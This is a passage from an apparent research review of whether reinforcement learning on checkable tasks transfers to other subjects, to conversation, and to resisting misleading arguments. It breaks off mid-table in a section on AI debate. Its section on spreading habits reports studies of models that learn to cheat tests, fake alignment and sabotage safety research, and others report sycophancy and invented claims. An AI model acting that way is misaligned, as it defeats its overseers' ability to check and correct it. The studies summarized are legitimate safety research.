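*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with the versions developers had trained them from, on 16 benchmarks. On average, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects the models had trained on and lowered it by 3.19 points in others. But the results varied so widely that these averages are a poor guide to how another model would do. A 7B programming model gained 30 points in its own subject and lost 23 elsewhere, while a 14B model from the same series gained about 25 points in its own subject and 24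 elsewhere. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own subjects.

Models trained on mathematics, programming or both improved by about 11 points on mathematics and 6 on programming, but their scores on medicine, law, finance and fact-checking barely changed (−0.27 points). The questions in these four subjects also have answer keys, but answering them requires people to interpret long documents and weigh loosely connected facts. This makes them more like questions of strategy than algebra problems are, so the result supports Finnveden's warning about relying on methods from technical fields.

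Hu and colleagues trained copies of a 1.5B model on 40,000 problems in mathematics, programming or other fields of knowledge. Training on mathematics made the model better at programming but worse at knowledge questions. Training on knowledge questions made it better at mathematics but worse at other knowledge questions. They suggest that fields such as law and medicine have less in common with each other than mathematics and programming do. If so, training on one such field may not prepare a model for another.

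Huan and Hu disagree partly because they started from different models. Huan's model had only been pretrained, so almost any practice at answering questions could help it. Hu's 1.5B model had already learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, so it had less to gain. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy in other subjects rose by 1.41 points, whereas it had fallen by 1.81 points in the 1.5B model. Whether the training helped or hurt in other subjects therefore depended on the starting model, although Hu and colleagues describe transfer as consistently weak.

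#### Which subjects benefit

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared six kinds of checkable problem. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 3,000 problems of one kind, then tested each copy on all six. Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the model had been trained on another kind of problem. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) improved substantially only when the model had been trained on that kind of problem.

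Cheng and colleagues think this is because pretraining text contains a lot of mathematics, programming and science, so the models already had the relevant knowledge and almost any practice helped them use it better. They had seen far fewer logic puzzles of this type, so they had to learn how to solve them. A comparison with other groups' models fits this explanation. Three 7B models trained mainly on mathematics and science scored at most 1% on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. A model trained on all six kinds of problem scored 39%.

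Training on other subjects helped with easy mathematics and programming problems but much less with hard ones. Cheng and colleagues also trained the 7B model on either ordinary mathematics problems or mostly hard ones. The hard problems raised its score on a competition for American school pupils from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered its score on simple programming tasks from 82.3% to 73.1%. Developers who want broad improvement may therefore have to accept less progress in the subject they train on. Training on all six subjects together avoided most of this trade-off, because the resulting model did about as well in each subject as the model trained only on that subject. However, it was trained on 18,000 problems, while each single-subject model was trained on 3,000.

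### What moves from puzzles to mathematics

These results show that scores in one subject can rise after training in another, but they don't show what the model carried over. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, examined a model's written reasoning to find out. They trained OLMo3, a 7B model, only on four kinds of logic puzzle, such as connecting islands with bridges. The model's earlier training had included mathematics, but the experiment added none.

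They then measured its pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct, on 100 very hard competition problems. They also used a classifier to label each passage of reasoning as, for example, a calculation, a check, a tentative idea or a decision to abandon an approach. The table shows how often some of these occurred in an average attempt at a mathematics problem.

| Training so far | Pass@32 | Checks | Tentative ideas | Abandoned approaches |
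|---|---|---|---|---|
| No puzzle training | 16% | 0.1 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Imitating correct puzzle solutions | 23% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.41 |
| Then ordinary RLVR on puzzles | 29% | 5.6 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| Or RLVR with a bonus for unusual solutions | 36% | Slightly fewer | More again | More again |

The model apparently learned general habits from the puzzles, such as checking a step and trying another approach when one fails. These are good candidates for transfer to philosophy, since a philosopher also has to propose a principle, look for counterexamples and sometimes give the principle up. But ordinary RLVR made the model less willing to change course, even though it still needed to explore other approaches on unfamiliar problems. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that once the model had learned to recognize the right approach to a puzzle, exploring others no longer earned it much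 reward.

To counter this, they gave a bonus to correct solutions that the model was unlikely to write before reinforcement learning. The bonus restored much of the exploration and raised pass@32 by another seven points. It required an answer key to identify the correct solutions. Philosophy has no answer key, so a bonus for unusual arguments would also reward unusual mistakes.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Each percentage point is one problem, so the overall rise of 20 points is more reliable than any single step. The puzzle solutions came from DeepSeek Reasoner, a stronger model that was already good at mathematics, so the OLMo3 model may have learned a mathematical style of reasoning by imitating it. Reinforcement learning on puzzles alone can't explain the first seven points of the rise.

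Some reasoning habits may also transfer more widely than others. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports that RLVR could fail completely on harder problems outside the training domain, depending on which reasoning strategy the model had learned. A model can learn a strategy that earns full reward in training but doesn't work elsewhere, and the reward doesn't measure this.

### New skill or better use of an old one

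Many researchers think RLVR mostly elicits abilities a model learned in pretraining, by making good reasoning more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues made the best-known case for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They found that models trained with RLVR beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models caught up when both had many attempts.

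For example, suppose a base model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts and training raises this to 60%. A test that allows one attempt would show a large improvement. But the base model already had a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts, so training made a solution it could already produce more common. *On the Limits of RLVR* offers a proof that RLVR mostly keeps a model within the range of solutions it could already produce.

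Some evidence for elicitation comes from training with random rewards. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B random rewards as a control in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*. Its score on a mathematics test still rose from 54.0% to 59.7%, close to the 60.6% it reached with their best method. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the model must have begun to use what it already knew, perhaps by answering in a more suitable form. The effect is unreliable, since the same treatment slightly lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B. Cheng and colleagues note that gains from uninformative rewards are much larger in Qwen than in other model families, so any transfer result obtained only with Qwen should be treated with caution.

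Elicitation doesn't explain all the gains from reinforcement learning. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the trained 7B model lost its advantage over its base model on competition mathematics once both had 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the trained 32B model stayed ahead of its base model throughout, and on zebra puzzles both sizes solved problems that their base models did not. Maniparambil and colleagues' model also solved many more problems within 32 attempts after training than before. Reinforcement learning seems more likely to add new abilities where pretraining supplied little, but a model may need some initial competence. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) found that 3B models failed at questions about cause and effect both before and after RLVR. Among models of 7B or more, RLVR beat supervised fine-tuning on kinds of causal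 question that the models had not trained on.

Elicitation would still be valuable in philosophy. Nobody can pick out the right answer from 64 essays on free will the way a mathematician with a proof checker can pick out a working proof from 64 attempts, so it matters more that a typical essay is good. But mathematics training would help only if it made good philosophical arguments more common, and not just arguments that resemble mathematics. It could also elicit only what the model learned from its pretraining text, which contains a lot of philosophy, though much of it is bad, as the reader quoted earlier complained.

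### From mathematics to conversation

The tests described so far all had answer keys. Yin and colleagues tested models on open-ended requests, which have none. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, which were competition mathematics, questions from many fields with known answers, or ordinary chatbot requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came from an automatic check of the final answer or from a reward model.

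Two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, tested conversation. In both, a language model judge compares each response with one from an older version of GPT-4. The score is roughly the share of comparisons the new model wins, and AlpacaEval adjusts it for length because judges tend to prefer longer answers.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | Programming (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
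|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many fields | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many fields | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

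The model trained on chat scored 79.2% in mathematics, almost the same as the 79.8% scored by the model trained on mathematics. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, and the chat model never saw a reference answer. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts produced a score of 76.4%. The elicitation account predicts these results. As with the philosophy students, though, the transfer was from unverifiable problems to verifiable ones, and the proposal depends on transfer in the opposite direction.

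Yin and colleagues say that the mathematics gains reflect better reasoning, because reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to 19.6% after mathematics training, and very few errors before training were due to format. However, they counted answers that fell into endless repetition as reasoning errors, so a model that had only learned to finish its answers would also have appeared to reason better.

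#### How much of the conversational gain is transfer

Mathematics training raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9. This gain is weaker evidence of transfer to open-ended questions than its size suggests, because the base model was very poor at conversation. On Arena-Hard, about a quarter of its responses ran until they hit the length limit, compared with 3% after mathematics training. Any training that taught it to answer the question and stop would have won it many more comparisons.

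A test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation, supports this explanation. Mathematics training raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2. Chat training with a reward model raised the same scores to 35.1 and 45.9. The Llama model also gained only about three points on MATH500, so it may have had less new skill to transfer. Even so, most of the Qwen model's conversational gain probably came from learning how to respond rather than from better reasoning.

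Training on more checkable questions did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which another group trained from the same base model on 230,000 questions from many fields, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. The reward model did not help much by itself either. On mathematics prompts, replacing the answer check with the reward model added 4.4 points, whereas switching to chat prompts with the same reward model added 27. The reward model had to be combined with chat prompts, probably because responses to a competition problem differ mainly in whether they are right, while responses to a request for advice can differ in many ways that people care about.

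The order of training also mattered. When Yin and colleagues trained the chat-trained model further on mathematics with an answer check, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. Training on mathematics first and chat second produced the best mathematics score of all, 83.2%, with an AlpacaEval score of 48.8 and an Arena-Hard score of 80.3. Developers who use RLVR as the last step could therefore lose some of what the model learned earlier.

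#### Preferred answers and true answers

A higher AlpacaEval score means that a judge preferred more of the model's answers, not that more of them were true. The reward model and the judge may also both score confident or attractive prose too highly. When Yin and colleagues replaced their judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model still scored higher than the mathematics-trained model, but their scores fell from 61.2 to 21.9 and from 29.9 to 8.9, respectively.

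The chat-trained model also kept its lead on Arena-Hard after a statistical adjustment for length and formatting (77.0 against 62.8), so longer answers with more headings don't fully explain its advantage. It may be more helpful. But on a question such as whether it is wrong to eat an animal that had a good life, a judge who doesn't know the answer may well prefer a clear, warm but mistaken argument to a muddled one that reaches the right conclusion. These experiments therefore show that mathematics training is a poor way to produce answers that judges like, but they leave open whether it produces better conclusions on questions that nobody can check.

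### Whether the thinking itself improves

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) also reports that open models trained mainly by RLVR on mathematics lag behind ordinary chatbots on general requests. The paper's remedy is to let a model reason at length before it answers ordinary requests, then score the answer with a reward model. This reward may not improve the reasoning, because the model can also score higher by writing a nicer answer.

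In *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*, Li, Pang and Yu (2026) separated thinking from answering by having one model write the thinking and another write the final answer. They used Qwen3 models of different sizes.

| Who wrote the thinking | Who wrote the answer | Mathematics | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.7B | 67.0% | 46.0% |
| 8B | 1.7B | 82.5% | 56.6% |
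| 1.7B | 8B | 66.0% | 61.2% |
| 8B | 8B | 83.5% | 67.7% |

In mathematics, performance depended almost entirely on the thinking. In conversation, better thinking raised the small model's score by about 11 points, but a better writer raised it by 15. Li and colleagues conclude that the thinking that models learn from verifiable tasks helps much less with general questions.

The title claims more than this experiment shows. The experiment compares models of different sizes, not copies of one model before and after RLVR, so it can't show what RLVR changed. The two tasks also differ in how much work remains after the thinking. A model that has finished thinking about a mathematics problem usually has the answer and only needs to copy it out, while a model asked for advice still has most of the writing to do. Better thinking alone also produced an improvement of 11 points, which is not negligible.

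A second experiment trained models directly on general questions with a reward model. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on questions written by experts, learned to write answers that scored better without learning to think better. Li and colleagues combined the original model's thinking with the trained model's answers, and the reverse. The trained model's answers beat the original model's every time, even when they followed the original model's thinking. The trained model's thinking, followed by the original model's answer, won only 53% of the time, which is hardly better than chance.

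Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with mathematics training. When the old model wrote the answer, using the new model's thinking raised accuracy from 55.0% to 62.6%. They take this as evidence that mathematics forces a model to improve its thinking. But the new model did almost as well (62.5%) when it continued from the old model's thinking, so the contrast is less clear than they suggest.

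To fix this, they first train only the thinking. The model still writes an answer and is rewarded for it, but training changes only the probabilities of the words in the thinking. A second stage trains both the thinking and the answer. Models trained this way beat ordinarily trained ones in 59% to 65% of comparisons. Their thinking more often covered who was asking and how to structure the answer, which could make answers more useful but does not make them more likely to be true.

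### Checklists as a partial substitute for an answer key

Developers can make open-ended answers somewhat easier to check with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. An LLM judge scores each response against the list, and the scores become the reward. For an essay on eating animals, the criteria might include stating the strongest objection and separating factual claims from moral ones. The judge can check these without knowing whether eating animals is wrong.

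A model trained on a judge's scores can learn to satisfy the judge without improving. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used a fixed rubric to train Qwen3-4B to write short stories. Its reward rose almost to the maximum, but an independent judge comparing its stories with the original model's found no steady improvement. They then had a frozen copy of the original model compare pairs of stories on one criterion at a time. Every 100 training steps, they added a new criterion and gave it half the total weight, so the model had less time to exploit the judge's quirks on any one criterion.

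Human readers preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On a separate fiction benchmark, the new method won 74% of comparisons with the original model, compared with 57.5% for a fixed rubric. The same approach improved answers by 14.6% on a benchmark of medical conversations.

The method relies on models being better at recognizing good work than at producing it, which the proposed ladder of AI philosophers also assumes. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3 models write several stories and choose the best. GPT-5.2, the standard of quality, tended to prefer the chosen story to one picked without comparison. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8B model than for the 4B. This is encouraging for the ladder, but readers can usually judge whether a story is enjoyable more reliably than whether an argument is sound, since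 they may find an argument convincing because they missed an error in it.

Jiang and colleagues tried to remove all judgment from the reward. Their method extracts important keywords from good responses to a request and checks whether a new response to that request contains them in a similar order. Small programs also check style features such as length and formatting. The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on five open-ended benchmarks from 11.6 to 39.8, slightly above the 37.3 reached with a reward model and the 37.2 reached with a rubric.

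Such checks take little compute and are hard to game with flattery, but they measure how closely an answer resembles the reference responses, which in this case came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini. Two essays on free will could both mention determinism, choice and responsibility in the same order and reach opposite conclusions. A rubric or keyword check can therefore verify parts of an answer without checking its conclusion.

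### When habits of conduct spread

Training can also change a model's dispositions, and a model trained with a grader it can fool may learn more than one bad habit. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making the tests pass without solving the problem. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where these tricks worked, and it learned to use them.

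The model also began to misbehave in ways its training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage research on AI safety. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools, which tests limited to conversation would have missed.

One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the other misbehavior largely disappeared. Whether learning to cheat led to other misbehavior therefore depended on how the instructions described the cheating. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions comes to act like the kind of character who would do that, while a model that has permission does not.

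This is far transfer, from programming to questions of conduct, of something developers don't want. It matters for the proposal because a model trained with an answer key it can exploit might learn to be dishonest, which could then affect its advice on subjects where nobody can detect the dishonesty. Davidson's contest clearly carries this risk because it rewards successful deception.

Good conduct can also transfer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, trained an older Claude model to advise people about ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehavior then fell to about zero on a quite different task, a test in which it faced temptation itself in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents explaining the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

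The models seem to have benefited from learning the reasons for a rule, like the people who learned the law of large numbers best from an explanation with examples. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the score on that test, but not the results of separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have missed the difference.

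## Experiments on models facing misleading arguments

A model with good judgment keeps a right answer when someone argues badly against it and gives up a wrong one when someone argues well. As with the game Bad News, a test needs both kinds of argument to tell good judgment from blanket distrust. But many experiments on language models test only whether the models keep right answers.

### Training a model both to resist and to give way

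Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, developed persuasion-balanced training to teach both abilities together. The training material comes from arguments between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, about trivia questions with known answers:

1. Each model answers the question without seeing the other's answer. Otherwise the second model usually just agrees.
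2. The models take turns to reply. The persuader writes three versions of its message, which appeal to logic, emotion or its own credibility. The listener writes an accepting reply and a resistant one. Each version starts a new branch, so one question produces a tree of possible conversations.
3. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.
4. Each message gets a point if its answer is right, plus all the points of the messages that follow from it.
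5. The researchers compare alternative replies to the same message and train a model to prefer the one with more points.

For example, one question asks which singer recorded three James Bond themes. If a model has correctly answered Shirley Bassey and the other model suggests Paul McCartney, keeping its answer earns more points than switching. If the model started with McCartney and the other suggests Bassey, switching earns more. The trees contained more examples of keeping an answer than of switching, so the researchers dropped some of the former to make the numbers equal. They then trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

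They also trained copies on only one kind of example. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B in new conversations about trivia.

| Training | Had the right answer, heard a case for a wrong one | Had a wrong answer, heard a case for the right one | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
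| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only on resistance made the model stubborn. Every challenge in its training examples was wrong, so it could score perfectly by rejecting them all, whatever their content. In one conversation, a model trained this way denied that Martin Peters had scored in the 1966 World Cup final and invented an own goal to explain the record. Some copies stopped answering questions, which is partly why this training didn't raise the score in the first column. It helped the smaller Llama-3.1-8B keep more of its right answers (up from 27% to 55%), but also cut the share of corrections it accepted from 59% to 19%.

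On a separate set of arguments for false claims, the original 70B model adopted the falsehood 61% of the time, compared with 23% after balanced training and 15% after resistance training. A test of resistance alone would therefore have favored the resistance-trained model, because the balanced model's advantage appears only when some of the arguments are right. If keeping an answer counts as judging the argument against it to be wrong, balanced training raised d′ from about 0.4 to 1.3, so the model became better at telling right arguments from wrong ones.

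Some of the benefit carried over to another subject. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had the 70B model discuss commonsense reasoning questions with the weaker 8B model. Before training, the pair averaged 78.5% when the weaker model spoke first but 73.2% when the stronger one did, because the stronger model then heard its partner's mistakes before it could correct them. After balanced training on trivia, the averages were 77.7% and 78.5%, respectively. These questions also had an answer key, and the persuaders were no stronger than the models they tried to persuade.

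The researchers then examined what made a trained 8B model change its answer. They could predict its decision 96% of the time from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other model sounded made no significant difference. The model had apparently learned to pick whichever answer it found more plausible, which works for trivia because plausible answers are often right. But a model that decides this way in ethics would mostly keep its existing opinions, including the mistaken ones.

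#### How well balance works on harder questions

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tried a similar method on exam questions from 13 subjects and on questions about safe behavior. They had GPT-4o-mini write arguments for right and wrong answers, and gave the tested model three in a row. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer.

| Treatment | Exams: gave up a right answer | Exams: corrected a wrong one | Safety: gave up a right answer | Safety: corrected a wrong one |
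|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Instruction to be cautious but open | 94.8% | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.3% |
| Resistance training | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Balanced training | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

The original model agreed with almost anyone, but after resistance training it rarely agreed at all. Balanced training worked well on safety questions, but on exam questions the model still abandoned nearly three quarters of its right answers. This is probably because it could often recognize a safe answer from the wording, but initially answered only 37% of the exam questions correctly. Training can't teach a model to choose the more plausible answer if it can rarely tell which one that is. The test questions came from the same two collections as the training questions, so even the good result on safety questions required little transfer.

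Adding a logical argument to a bare assertion didn't make GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini better at telling corrections from errors. They accepted 7 percentage points more of the corrections and 8 points more of the errors. In Davidson's terms, these arguments were a symmetric technique. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. Models were always less likely to switch when their original answer was right, and the rebuttals that persuaded them tended to be better reasoned. But they switched 84.5% of the time after a casual, assertive reply, and those changes included both good and bad ones.

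### Do reasoning models hold their ground?

If training on verifiable problems teaches a model to resist misleading arguments, models that reason at length should be hard to talk out of a correct answer. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked nine such models 700 factual questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they raised eight objections in a row, such as "Are you sure?", a claim that most people disagree, or a suggested wrong answer.

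Eight of the nine models were more consistent than GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason at length. But their consistency varied widely. GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer in 30 of 621 conversations, while Claude 4.5 did so in 347 of 664, although Claude had answered the most questions correctly at the start. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was one of the two most effective objections against every model. Claiming to be an expert was generally the least effective.

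This is weak evidence about training because GPT-4o differs from the other models in many ways besides how it learned to reason. The test also measured only resistance, and the objections contained no real arguments, so a model could do well by ignoring them.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, ran Qwen3-32B with its thinking switched on and off. Under pressure, the model gave up a right answer on 12% of general-knowledge questions with thinking and 30% without. On harder exam questions, the figures were 17.5% and 37%. Thinking helped the model resist pressure. But switching it off doesn't undo the model's reasoning training, so the experiment can't show what that training contributed.

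In about half of the cases where the thinking model first gave in, it had still reached the right answer in its reasoning. In these cases, it lacked the disposition to stand by an answer it had the skill to work out. For example, it correctly placed the tonsils between two folds at the back of the mouth. When the user asked whether it was sure, it reached the same answer in its reasoning but then gave a different one. The model abandoned the right answer in its reasoning, or reached no clear conclusion there, on only about 6% of the general-knowledge questions.

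#### Firm answers and good judgment

A model can also change its mind less often simply because it is more confident. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated this from how much a suggestion influences the model. (Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear.) They first measured the model's lead, which is how strongly it prefers its own answer to the one a user will suggest:

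lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

The push is how much the suggestion reduces this lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose the suggestion gives two models a push of 2 each. The first initially assigns its own answer 20 times the probability of the suggested one, a lead of about 3 on a natural-log scale, so it keeps its answer. The second assigns its own answer 2.7 times the probability, a lead of about 1, so it switches. Counting changed answers would make the first model look more resistant, even though the suggestion influenced both equally.

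Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models, taken at stages from pretraining to release. Training after pretraining made the lead of a model's preferred answer over the alternatives two to twenty times as large, without making the models much more accurate. It also made every later version more likely to give up its answer when a user objected without giving a reason, whereas the models with only pretraining mostly kept theirs. When the user named an alternative, OLMo-2 abandoned even its firmest answers, while the released version of Qwen2.5 gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers. The test questions had answer keys, the users' suggestions were one sentence long, and none of the models reasoned before answering.

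Tests with images and video also show large differences between models. When users denied correct answers in *Benchmarking Gaslighting Negation Attacks Against Reasoning Models* (Zhu et al., 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on visual mathematics fell by 35 points. *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026) ran a similar test with videos and found that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell only from 67% to 61%, while Qwen3-VL's fell from 66% to 24%. The two models were about equally accurate before users disagreed, so differences in ability can't easily explain why Qwen3-VL gave in so much more.

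### What changes after RLVR

The most direct evidence comes from comparing a model just before and just after RLVR. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using two open models whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. GPT-5.5 wrote rebuttals in four increasingly forceful forms, from simple disagreement to an argument with citations. The researchers counted how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many changed from wrong to right.

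| Model and questions | Gave up a right answer, before and after RLVR | Corrected a wrong answer, before and after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, school mathematics | 53.5%, 60.6% | 40.4%, 37.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B, medicine | 82.2%, 81.6% | 77.0%, 80.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B, school mathematics | 23.0%, 24.6% | 73.5%, 62.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B, medicine | 69.9%, 71.9% | 82.4%, 84.5% |

RLVR did not make either model clearly harder to mislead. In mathematics, where answers are easiest to check, both models abandoned right answers slightly more often and wrong answers slightly less often, though some of these changes are within the margin of error. After RLVR, OLMo 3 was more likely to abandon a right answer in mathematics than a wrong one. Both models are small and had one training run each, and larger models that reason at length might respond differently.

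This is not very surprising, because in ordinary RLVR nobody disputes the model's answer, so the model gets no practice judging whether an objection is sound. Developers could provide this practice by having another model dispute the answer before the automatic check, as long as some of the disputed answers were wrong.

Researchers disagree about which earlier stage makes models too agreeable. Yang and colleagues found that most of the tendency was already present after models were pretrained and trained to imitate example answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that OLMo-3-7B's agreement with users more than doubled during DPO. This agreement persisted through RLVR, so neither study suggests that RLVR removes the problem.

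### Planted hints and false premises

Misleading information sometimes comes with the question rather than after the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt says that a Stanford professor favors a certain wrong answer, or includes what looks like a leaked answer key. A model might reasonably give some weight to a professor's opinion, but it should still notice when its own working contradicts that opinion.

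*Thought Branches* (2025) studied how such hints affect a model's reasoning. The researchers copied part of the reasoning that a model wrote after seeing a hint and had the model continue it without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The error usually came from the hint's influence on many small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider a step, rather than from a single sentence. Models also wrote "Wait", a common sign of reconsidering, 30% less often when they had seen a hint. Training on puzzles strengthened this kind of checking in the experiment by Maniparambil and colleagues, but a misleading hint can apparently weaken it.

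A question can also assume something false. *BrokenMath* (2025) tests this with theorems from 2025 mathematics competitions, altered to be false and checked by an expert. A good response disproves the statement and works out what the original theorem was. Models more often accepted the false version when they struggled with the original problem. Mathematics is one of the main subjects of RLVR, so these failures are a reason to be cautious about expecting models to spot false assumptions in other subjects. If the same pattern holds in philosophy, models will be easiest to mislead on the hardest questions, where people most need help.

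### Training for consistent answers

Developers don't need to know the right answer to train a model to ignore misleading hints. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) did this in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo questions and saved its reasoning. They then added a biasing feature to each prompt, such as a user's suggested answer, and trained the model to give its original reasoning anyway.

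Training on this one bias reduced biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks with the same bias, and by an average of 37% on biases the model had not trained on. This is some of the best evidence that resistance to one kind of misleading influence can extend to others. However, the tests used multiple-choice questions with known answers, and the biases were simple cues rather than developed arguments.

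Developers could use this method directly on philosophical questions. But it can't correct an answer that was wrong from the start, and neither can a penalty for answers that change with the order of the cases. A model that learned to treat every objection as a bias would also become as stubborn as the models trained only to resist persuasion.

Training on good conduct may produce more selective resistance. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) tested models with instructions to play a harmful or a helpful character. Playing a harmful medical character lowered the ordinary model's score by about 0.25 but the trained model's by only 0.12. Playing a helpful character raised both scores by about 0.09, so the trained model was less responsive to harmful instructions but not to helpful ones. However, instructions to play a character are not arguments,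 and recognizing a harmful role may be much easier than finding a mistake in someone's reasoning.

### Debates with a judge

Another approach is to have two models argue for opposite answers while a person or a third model decides who is right. Researchers hope each debater will expose the other's mistakes, so that even a judge who knows less can find the truth.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024), two language models that had read a story debated questions about it in front of judges who had not. One model argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive by having them write several arguments and use the one that a judge model rated highest. This improved the judges'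 accuracy, which suggests that it helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates, and judge models became more accurate. When the researchers instead trained a single adviser to persuade the judge with no opponent, accuracy did not improve in the same way. Both experiments used questions about texts, where a debater can quote a passage to prove a point, which is usually not possible in a debate about ethics.

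The advantage of debate also depends on the subject. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges on tasks that included mathematics, programming and logic. On every task, the judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser arguing a randomly assigned side. When the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see, debate also helped the judges do better than they did alone, but on other tasks the results of that comparison were mixed. Debaters in philosophy usually have no hidden text, so the mixed results are probably the better guide to how debate would work there.

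Rewarding persuasion without rewarding truth can be dangerous. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing a listener's beliefs. The models became much more persuasive, but when trained against a stubborn listener, they went from inventing about one claim per conversation to more than six. They also invented claims in settings they hadn't trained in. Davidson's advisor would get a similar reward, which supports his decision not to release it.

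#### Judges who already hold strong beliefs

Most debate experiments use questions that judges have no strong feelings about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead used claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Experts had checked the 121 claims against scientific articles, so there was an answer key. Half of the 68 American judges held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were skeptics.

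Each judge first decided whether a claim was true and rated their confidence. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could ask them questions. In the comparison condition, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. The judge then answered again. Each condition had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
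|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
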